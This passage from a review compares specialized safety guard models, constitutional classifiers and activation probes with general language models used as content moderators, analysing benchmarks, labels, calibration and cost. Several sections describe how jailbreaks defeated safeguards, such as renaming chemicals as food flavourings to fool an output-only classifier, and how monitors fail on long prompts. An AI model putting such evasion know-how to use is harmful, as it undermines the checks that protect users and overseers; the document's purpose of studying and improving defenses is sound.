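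The choice of which guards to test explains much more. Llama Guard 4, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard appear in both studies, in the same or a later version, and none performed well in either except on prompt injection. The guards that matched general models on plain requests were ones that BELLS had not tested. If WildGuard had been tested in 2025, it would have been much harder to claim that specialized training adds little.

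The prompts changed too. Llama Guard 4's recall rose from about 63% to 70%, probably because the prompts were easier, since its weights are fixed and both studies ran it on plain requests. This rise is only a rough measure of the prompts' effect, but it is too small to explain why other guards scored above 90%. Easier prompts could still have hidden differences among the leading systems, because systems that catch 93% to 96% have few prompts left on which to differ.

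The result also depends on how the systems are scored. The strongest general models still win under the old BELLS formula, which favors a single product that handles everything. Applied to the new results, that formula gives gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 about 0.95, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 0.88 and Lakera Guard about 0.86. Lakera Guard is the only specialized system that can be scored this way, because no other took both the plain and the disguised tests. Waibl and colleagues let operators choose a different tool for each job, and guards do much better by that standard. Running Qwen3Guard and WildGuard on the disguised requests would show whether a good guard model can handle both jobs by itself.

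## Why do comparisons of guard models and general models disagree?

The weights of Meta's Llama Guard 4 are fixed, yet it caught 70% of harmful prompts in BELLS-O and only 33% of harmful items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a test of 14 guard models by Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026). WildGuard caught 92.5% in the first test and 74% in the second. These gaps must come from differences in which items the researchers chose, who labelled them and how they ran the models. The gaps are also much larger than the one between the best guard and the best general model in BELLS-O, so a different test could easily produce a different winner.

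### Errors in opposite directions

One cause of disagreement is that systems are tested on different items, which is easy to fix by giving every system the same ones. Hu (2026) did this for *Safety-Flag*, using about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The items include jailbreaks, hateful statements, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Six open general models had to choose between option A (flag the item) and option B (don't flag it), while four guard models gave their verdicts in their usual format.

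Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are general models of about the same size, but Llama wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. For example, Llama flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents, and OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. General models would therefore look far too cautious in a study that tested only Llama and far too lenient in one that tested only OLMo.

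For the comparison with guards, Hu left out a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, which guards aren't built to make. The next table gives averages over the other six benchmarks. The averages for individual general models are calculated from Hu's results on each benchmark.

| Model | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% |
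| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 11% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% |

Hu concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms but that several miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. ShieldGemma is the clearest example, since its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard balances the two errors best, but its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks, as does Aegis's.

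The finding that general models raise more false alarms than guards depends partly on which general models are tested. The general models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average, against 10% for the guards, but without Llama-3.1-8B their average drops to 23%. OpenAI's more recent gpt-5.4-mini, one of a few other models Hu ran for reference, wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items across all seven benchmarks and missed 19% of harmful ones, rates comparable to the guards'. The tendency to raise false alarms may be a feature of small general models from around 2024 rather than of all general models.

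The order of the answers mattered too. Option A always meant "flag", so a model that tended to answer A would look overcautious. Hu swapped the letters for four general models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flagged, fell from 88% to 37%, while OLMo's rate on the moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. So part of the models' apparent strictness or leniency was a preference for a letter. The guards didn't have to choose between letters, so this problem affected only the general models.

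The guards were better calibrated as well. Their average calibration error was 13% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general models, all of which were overconfident. But an operator can correct most of this with a method called temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a fixed number T:

p(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here z is the logit for flagging minus the logit for not flagging. If z is 6, the original score is 99.8%, and setting T to 6 lowers it to 73%. The verdict stays the same because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of z. Hu chose T for each general model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. The calibration error fell to about 12% for Llama-3.1-8B and to 5% or less for the other five, all below the guards' uncorrected average. Temperature scaling might improve the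 guards too, so uncorrected calibration is a poor reason to choose either type of model.

Operators can also use confidence to send the items a model is least certain about to human reviewers, but temperature scaling can't improve this use. When Hu set aside the least confident half, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remaining items fell from 14% to 4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models, but too many of its errors had high confidence for setting items aside to help much.

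### What the ranking rewards

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard comes first, with a recall of 84%, but it also flagged 46% of the safe items and comes fifth on accuracy. Ranking by recall alone favours indiscriminate flagging. A program that flagged every item would have come first, with a recall of 100%. Because 55% of the test items are harmful, that program would also have had an F1 score of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards.

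Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on its "controversial" label. Harsh and colleagues, like the BELLS-O researchers, counted this label as harmful. When they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 47% and it dropped from first place to tenth, while the share of its flags that were correct rose from 69% to 89%. In BELLS-O, the same change lowered its recall by only about 13 points, presumably because fewer of the harmful prompts there were borderline.

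All 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested are specialized safety classifiers. The paper's abstract reports that "general-purpose guard models outperform specialized ones", but "general-purpose" here means guards that cover many kinds of harm, as opposed to narrow ones such as MetaHateBERT, which detects hate speech. The finding is therefore not evidence that general models beat guard models. MetaHateBERT is also a poor example of how narrow coverage lowers a guard's score, because it caught only 20% of the hate speech, compared with 16% of harmful items overall.

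An operator can avoid choosing between recall and precision in the abstract by deciding what each error costs. Hu uses this formula:

cost per item = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Whether a guard model or a general model is the better choice depends on the share of items that are harmful and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. WildGuard, a guard model, wrongly flagged 13% of harmless items and missed 11% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, wrongly flagged 20% and missed 9%. If half the items are harmful, Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice once a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are harmful, a miss has to be about 300 times as bad. These break-even points are rough because the two-point gap in miss rates could easily be chance, but the hundredfold difference between them comes almost entirely from the change in the share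 of harmful items.

This explains how two careful studies of the same models can recommend different ones. A study that uses a balanced test set and weights misses heavily will tend to favour whichever model flags more, while one that uses ordinary traffic will favour whichever flags less, even if it misses a great deal. When Hu applied the formula to the general models with both errors weighted equally, OLMo had the lowest combined error wherever 5% or fewer of the items were harmful, although it missed half of the harmful ones.

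### Familiar test items

Guard developers often train on public collections of harmful prompts, and researchers often use the same collections as tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), all ten guards tested did worse on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks, though the new prompts were few and also of a different kind.

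A guard's score can fall on new data for reasons other than memorization. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper about a competing detector, reports that a small model from Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 items from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The harmful items in that second set are plain requests without any jailbreak wrapped around them, and Protect AI built its model to detect prompt injection. The paper treats the drop as a failure to generalize to new attacks, but the model may have been tested on a task it wasn't built for, like the jailbreak detectors in BELLS that missed nearly every plain harmful request.

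A better way to find out whether a test is too easy is to include a classifier that can't understand the prompts. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a study of 15 defences. They used a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. Its only input was which words and punctuation marks a prompt contained. They trained it on part of a pool of public datasets and tested it on the rest of that pool, then on datasets not used in training.

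| System | F1 on the same datasets | F1 on other datasets | Recall on the same datasets | Recall on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 0.76 | 0.57 | 62% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.94 | 0.58 | 92% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 73% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 92% | 94% |

On the datasets it had trained on, the random forest performed nearly as well as Llama Guard 2, a model with billions of parameters. On the other datasets, its F1 was higher than Llama Guard 2's because it almost never raised a false alarm, but it caught only 40% of the harmful prompts. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public data represent real attacks well, in which case classifiers that need little compute are good enough, or language models do generalize better and the public data are too limited to show it.

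Because F1 depends on the share of harmful items, the two F1 columns can't be compared directly. Granite Guardian caught slightly more of the harmful prompts in the second set, yet its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.56. Its false-positive rate did rise, from about 2% to 5%. But harmful prompts made up 16% of the first set and only 3.5% of the second, and that alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.77. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might think that the model had memorized the first set. (The researchers all work at IBM, which makes Granite Guardian. It had the highest F1 of the ready-made products on the first set.)

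### Labels that measure something else

Another, simpler explanation for low scores in the 14-guard benchmark is that it mostly measures how closely each guard agrees with Perspective about fragments of web text. About 85% of its items come from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings whose scores changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. Harsh and colleagues labeled an item from this collection harmful if its highest Perspective score was above 0.5, and many of the items labeled harmful this way are merely rude. All the benchmark's safe items and nearly three quarters of its harmful ones got their labels from these scores.

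Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent items but only 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues describe its low recall as dangerous conservatism, but at least part of it is a difference in rules, as it was on Bluesky. The cutoff matters as well, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the share of harmful items in the benchmark from 55% to 91%. (The three researchers work at the company Domyn, which had no model of its own in the test.)

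Researchers have known for years that there is no generally accepted taxonomy of unsafe content. GuardBench acknowledged this in 2024, as Harsh and colleagues note. The benchmark combined 40 datasets and tested 13 models, mostly versions of Llama Guard and older toxicity classifiers. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticized organizations for still inventing their own taxonomies, with little connection to regulations or to the rules that platforms enforce. It also noted that one category name can cover very different risks in different settings. For example, a privacy violation on social media differs from one in a human resources department.

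Even operators who share a taxonomy can differ on how strictly to apply it. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues tested moderation models at several levels of strictness and found that performance varied substantially between them. A guard tuned for a strict operator can therefore beat a general model on a strict operator's labels and lose to the same general model on a lenient operator's.

A single label can also hide why a model made an error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) split the overall labels of two toxicity datasets into separate criteria. The language models had generally done well on the overall labels, but on one criterion most of their errors were false alarms triggered by superficial features of the text. On the other criteria, the kind of error depended on the dataset. A model could therefore score well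 on a benchmark that rarely tests its weak criterion but do badly on a platform where that criterion decides most cases.

### Unequal contestants

The largest recent comparison, *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines 37 sources into about 184,000 samples of text, images, audio and video. It compares seven general models with eight guards and gives each model three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well the model detects harmful requests, and utility measures how often it lets ordinary ones through. Reliability measures how rarely it raises false alarms on two kinds of trick input, described below. The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a model that does very badly on one can't fully make up for it on the others.

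The general models MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and second, with scores of 91.9 and 87.6. The best guard model, OmniGuard-7B, came third with 86.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that general models already have strong moderation ability without special training.

On the same test items, whether OmniGuard-7B beats a general model depends on which one it is compared with. It scores 6 points below MiMo-V2.5, the best general model, which has 311 billion parameters to OmniGuard's 7 billion. But OmniGuard was fine-tuned from a general model of its own size, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and it scores 6 points above that model, whose three scores work out at 79.8 overall.

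The two reliability tests are the most original part of the study. In one, the researchers replaced the content of harmful requests with blanks, such as a white image or silent audio, and checked whether the models still flagged them. In the other, they paired harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions that often accompany jailbreaks, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown.

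MultiGuard had the highest safety score of all 15 models on jailbreaks, at 95.2, so a benchmark containing only jailbreaks would have ranked it first. But it also flagged 77% of the blank inputs on average, which means it was often not responding to the content. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none of the blank inputs, but it flagged 59% of the harmless videos paired with suspicious instructions.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the general models into guards. The largest, Qwen3-Omni-30B, gained about 14 points on safety but lost 12 on reliability, so its overall score barely changed. Whether the training helped therefore depends on whether a test includes harmless inputs that look like attacks. The three guards also had an advantage on safety because they were trained on other samples from the same collection as the test items.

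The labels need some caution as well. Most came from the original datasets, but where those were missing or in conflict, several language models voted on a new one, and people corrected the samples on which the models disagreed. This could favour general models, whose judgments probably resemble those of other general models. Four of the best systems averaged 90% accuracy on clear-cut categories such as illegal activity, but only 73% on unlicensed professional advice and 55% on sensitive topics such as politics. In those last two categories a wrong answer may often just mean a different opinion. (Three of the nine researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Five of the eight guards are built on Qwen models, but none of them finished in the top two.)

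### What a fair test would need

Most published comparisons use models well behind the strongest now available. Hu's 2026 study tested six general models, all from 2025 or earlier, and Omni-UBench's general models include Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guards are often just as old. ModerationBench and BELLS-O used newer general models, but neither included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Newer models won't necessarily do better on these benchmarks. In Safety-Flag, gpt-5.4-mini was slightly less accurate than the much older Qwen2.5-32B. But results from 2024 models aren't enough to decide what an operator should install today.

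A fairer comparison of a guard with a general model would follow these rules:

- Write the rules down before collecting any labels, have people apply them, and report how often they disagree. Give every system the same rules if it can take them. If a guard has a fixed taxonomy, report its results on the harms it covers separately from the rest.
- Use items that nobody published before the models were trained. Run a simple word-based classifier on them too, and if it does nearly as well as the language models, find harder items.
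- Include ordinary messages, borderline ones and harmless ones that look like attacks, and report each group separately. To show that a system's false-positive rate on ordinary messages is below about 0.1%, a test needs at least 3,000 of them.
- Set each system's threshold on separate data so that all of them have the same false-positive rate, then compare recall. For systems that give only a verdict, report both error rates and work out the cost at a realistic share of harmful messages.
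- Give the general model more than one version of the instruction, and swap the order of the answers if it has to choose between options. Choose the best version on separate data, as a careful operator would.
- Compare the guard with its own base model, with a current general model that costs about the same to run, and with the strongest general model available. Report each result separately instead of averaging over "general models".
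- Decide in advance how to count refusals, unreadable answers and labels such as "controversial", and show how the ranking changes under the other choice.
- Publish every verdict, with the version of each model and the date of the test, and disclose whether any of the researchers work for a company whose model is being tested.

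## What does safety training add to a model of the same generation?

Many of the general models that beat guards in published tests were newer or much larger than the guards. Comparing a guard with its own base model removes both advantages. OpenAI, which makes both kinds of model, published results for two such pairs in October 2025.

### The same model with and without safety training

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which apply whatever policy a developer supplies, with the general gpt-oss models they are built on. It also includes the larger general model gpt-5-thinking and OpenAI's internal specialized model, Safety Reasoner. In the main test, each model had to classify a text under several policies at once. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

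| Model | Type | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Specialized | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specialized | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | Specialized | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
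| gpt-5-thinking | General | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Each safeguard model beat its base model on all three tests. On the multi-policy test, safety training added 13.8 points to the larger model and 11.5 to the smaller one. The larger general model scored only 0.4 points higher than the smaller one.

The strict scoring makes these gains look bigger. If there were five policies and a model's errors on them were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and 32.5% would mean about 80%. OpenAI published neither the number of policies nor the size of the test set. On the two public tests, safety training added between 2.5 and 4.2 points.

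The models' ranking also changes between tests. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to an open-source chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both safeguard models. OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt for that test and its internal policies for the 2022 set. A model trained to reason through policies may gain less when the policy is short. OpenAI's own policies and labels may also favour the models it trained for moderation, so the ToxicChat gains are probably a better guide for other developers.

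OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the policy, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but the comment favours more specialization, at least for an operator who has the labels and a stable policy.

The safeguard models also lost some resistance to manipulation. In one test, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when its instructions forbid it. The smaller general model passed 64% of the time and its safeguard version 51%. OpenAI considers this loss less important for a model that users don't talk to directly. It could still matter, because the text that a classifier checks may contain instructions meant for the classifier.

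Safety training can fail to help if the task differs from the training examples. For instance, Llama Guard 4 did worse on Bluesky's rules than the general model that the researchers treated as its base. The format matters as well as the rules. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with the smallest Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on prompts and replies. They rewrote 1,000 public safety cases as longer conversations and as logs of AI agents at work, then trained the guard further on all the versions.

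On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, the retrained guard's F1 rose by an average of 45 points. It nearly matched GPT-5.2 on agent logs, and its F1 on ordinary prompts and replies barely changed. The original guard therefore failed on these benchmarks largely because its training was narrow, not because it was small. Pham and colleagues did not test the general Qwen model that the guard was built on, so it isn't clear whether the original safety training made the model worse at these formats or just didn't teach them.

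### What a guard inherits from its base model

A guard's base model determines much of what it can understand, such as languages, slang and chemistry. If general models improve at this, guards built on them should improve too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. They also had the guards judge answers to these prompts and the reasoning that the answering models wrote out beforehand. Some results:

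| Guard | Base model | Year | F1 on prompts | F1 on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | Llama 2 | 2023 | 39.9% | 24.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | Llama 3 | 2024 | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 73.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 | 2025 | 66.5% | 50.7% |
| NemotronGuard (8B) | Llama 3.1 | 2025 | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| PolyGuard (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 | 2025 | 83.5% | 65.9% |
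| PolyGuard (8B) | Qwen2.5 | 2025 | 91.2% | 82.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | Qwen3 | 2026 | 88.2% | 76.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Qwen3 | 2026 | 88.3% | 84.3% |

Guards built on Qwen models generally did better than guards of similar size built on other families, and larger guards usually beat smaller ones from the same family. Wu and colleagues conclude that the size and ability of the base model are key factors. The two YuFeng guards score almost the same on prompts, but the larger one scores 8 points higher on written reasoning, which most guard developers don't train on. A stronger base model may matter most for material that the safety training didn't cover.

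But the base model is not the only factor. NemotronGuard and Llama Guard 3 are both built on Llama 3.1 and the same size, yet NemotronGuard scored 13 points higher on prompts. Llama Guard 4 has a newer base model than Llama Guard 3 but scored lower. The Qwen-based guards also had far more training data than some of the others, with up to 2.8 million examples compared with about 14,000 for the first Llama Guard. In addition, one of the three models that labelled the test was a Qwen model. When Wu and colleagues compared two guards with the same base model but different amounts of training data, they called the result "suggestive rather than causal", and their comparison of base models deserves the same caution.

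*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are Claude models fine-tuned as filters. The researchers fine-tuned models of five sizes from one Claude series, using the same settings and amount of training data. Larger models caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. As input classifiers, they also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack missing from their training data. This is good evidence that larger base models make better guards, but the experiment didn't test whether newer ones do.

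Inheritance can explain how a guard loses to a later general model even if safety training helped every year. The scores in this table are invented:

| Year | General model | Guard fine-tuned from that year's model | Gain from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2025 | 77 | 86 | 9 |
| 2026 | 84 | 91 | 7 |

The 2024 guard beats the general models of 2024 and 2025 but loses to the one from 2026. Anyone who tests the 2024 guard against the 2026 general model will find that the specialized classifier loses, while a comparison within any single year will find that it wins. In general, a guard falls behind once general models have improved by more than its safety training added:

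later general model's score − original base model's score > gain from safety training

Here general models improve by 7 points a year and the 2024 guard began 10 points ahead, so its lead lasts about 17 months. Repeating the safety training on the new base model restores the lead. The labelled examples therefore stay useful longer than the guard, provided the rules and attacks haven't changed too much.

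This argument assumes that newer general models are better at detecting harm, which wasn't always true in BELLS-O. A guard can stay competitive for years if general models improve mainly at other things, or if the task is easy enough that good systems already score near the maximum.

### Finance, medicine and law

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors, but a classifier that hasn't learned the term could easily fail to flag the request. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter guard model to recognize requests like this in finance, medicine and law.

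The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. Harmless requests came from Wikipedia articles. Three other general models then assigned each item to a category of harm or marked it harmless, and the researchers kept it only if at least two models chose the same category. About a third of the guard's 56,653 training examples came from the three professional fields.

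On the specialist test, ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3% on prompts, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, the next best guard. On replies, the scores were 92.7% and 77.4%. The paper highlights this 15-point lead, but another guard, Aegis, scored 87.2%, so ExpGuard's lead over the best competitor was 5.5 points. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint both scored below 1%, which isn't surprising for tools built to catch things like insults and threats.

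When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its F1 fell to 85.3% on prompts, about WildGuard's level, but only to 92.0% on replies. Training on technical terms therefore explains most of ExpGuard's lead on prompts but very little of its lead on replies. Harm may be easier to recognize in replies because it is explicit there and only implied in a jargon-filled request. On public benchmarks, ExpGuard did about as well as WildGuard, so the specialist training did not obviously hurt its performance elsewhere.

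The results don't show that ExpGuard is better than a general model at recognizing harms in finance, medicine and law, because the main comparison includes only other guards and moderation services. The test labels also came originally from general models. Some of the researchers, who had worked in banking, checked the financial labels and nearly always agreed with them (a kappa of 0.89 on prompts and 0.98 on replies). Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the labels in those fields. The close agreement suggests that general models could already recognize most of the financial harms. If so, ExpGuard's main achievement is distillation, training a small model to reproduce the judgments of larger ones.

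### From a constitution to a classifier

For the constitutional classifiers, Anthropic also had general models write the training examples. They start from a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version allows content on high-school chemistry and forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful without refusing writes requests for every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic also translates and paraphrases this material or wraps it in known jailbreaks, and has a language model invent more attacks. It then fine-tunes a Claude model on the results and on harmless text from contractors.

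This process gives the classifier information that a prompted model doesn't have. The generating model writes each request for a given category, so nobody has to infer the label from the text. A forbidden request keeps its label when it is translated or hidden in a story. The classifier can therefore learn from disguised examples that a general model might misjudge from the text alone.

Anthropic fine-tuned an early prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited outside testers to break it. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

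For the next version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. With these classifiers, Claude blocked 95% of a new set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

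The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger general model of the same generation, as a prompted classifier with plain instructions, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these versions, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by performance on the jailbreak set, which probably makes the 95% figure slightly too high.

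Later work found a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. An attacker could tell Claude to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. The table compares it with the older design and with two successors that need less compute. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got more than five of the target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

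| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (production version) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

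If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, the production version would add less than 1%. Some of the saving came from newer base models and more efficient software.

The improvement in protection is less certain. The three newer systems had only one, two and five serious jailbreaks, so their order could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the production version and the older design. The bounties and questions also changed during the project. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their reconstruction of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop happened before the changes in this paper. All the rates in the table include justified refusals, so they are upper limits on the rates of wrongful refusals.

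### How probes work

The probe in Anthropic's production system is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has worked out so far. A linear probe is a logistic regression, like the simplest spam filters, with activations as its features:

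p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b equal to −0.5, w·h + b is 1 and the score is 0.73. A real probe uses thousands of activations, which come from a model that has already interpreted the text, unlike the words that a spam filter counts.

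A probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot already computes the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that uses activations from every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A linear probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a fine-tuned classifier about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

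### A probe against its own model

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with prompting. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and prompted Flash and two related models to classify the same requests. The table shows four of their nine measures. The weighted error combines all nine and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

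| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
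| Plain linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |

The improved probe came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed fewer known jailbreaks and flagged fewer harmless security questions, but raised more false alarms on ordinary prompts, which count most in the weighted error. The paper says a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but Flash and Pro rank ahead of every probe in its results table. The differences at the top are within the margin of error.

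The plain linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole text. An attack that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt accounts for only 1/9,000 of that average. The improved probe scores short stretches of text and takes the highest result. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts, so the better design made up for the lack of long ones. They caution that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting, though Google has used the findings in deploying probes on Gemini.

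A probe did much better than general models in a November 2026 study by Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, the company's general model. In long sessions in which an AI agent carried out computer tasks, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general model prompted with the same cybersecurity policy, caught 72.7%. The researchers set both systems to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample.

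The labels probably explain part of this lead. A language model labelled the passages by working through a series of policy questions in several steps. The probe trained on about a million of these labels, and the test labels came from the same process. Kimi K3 judged each passage in a single step using only the policy, and had not been trained to match the labelling model's decisions. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a one-step classifier in this way without being better than the process that labelled its training data.

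On isolated requests, which were unlike most of the probe's training data, the general models did better when false alarms had to be rare. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged one harmless request. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably prefer Kimi K3's results, if it could afford to run the model on every request.

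Other work also suggests that probes are sensitive to what they were trained on. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that probes often separate broad collections of harmful and harmless text well, but that harmful help and legitimate analysis can concern the same material. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a study that tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one, was only 0.59 to 0.69 (guessing gives 0.5). The paper also cites evidence that probes beat plain prompting only when they have enough labelled examples.

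### Is a probe specialized or general?

A probe is specialized if classifiers are sorted by the purpose of their final stage of training. Its weights are useful only for detecting the kind of harm it was trained on, and someone has to write a policy and collect labels before it can work. This counts against the strong version of the bitter-lesson claim, that specialized training adds little.

Reflection AI's probe has 350,000 parameters and relies on the 501-billion-parameter model it reads for nearly all of its ability. A defender of the claim that specialized classifiers keep losing could cite this dependence, but it better supports the inheritance argument. A good base model and safety training both help, and a probe combines them with unusually little extra compute.

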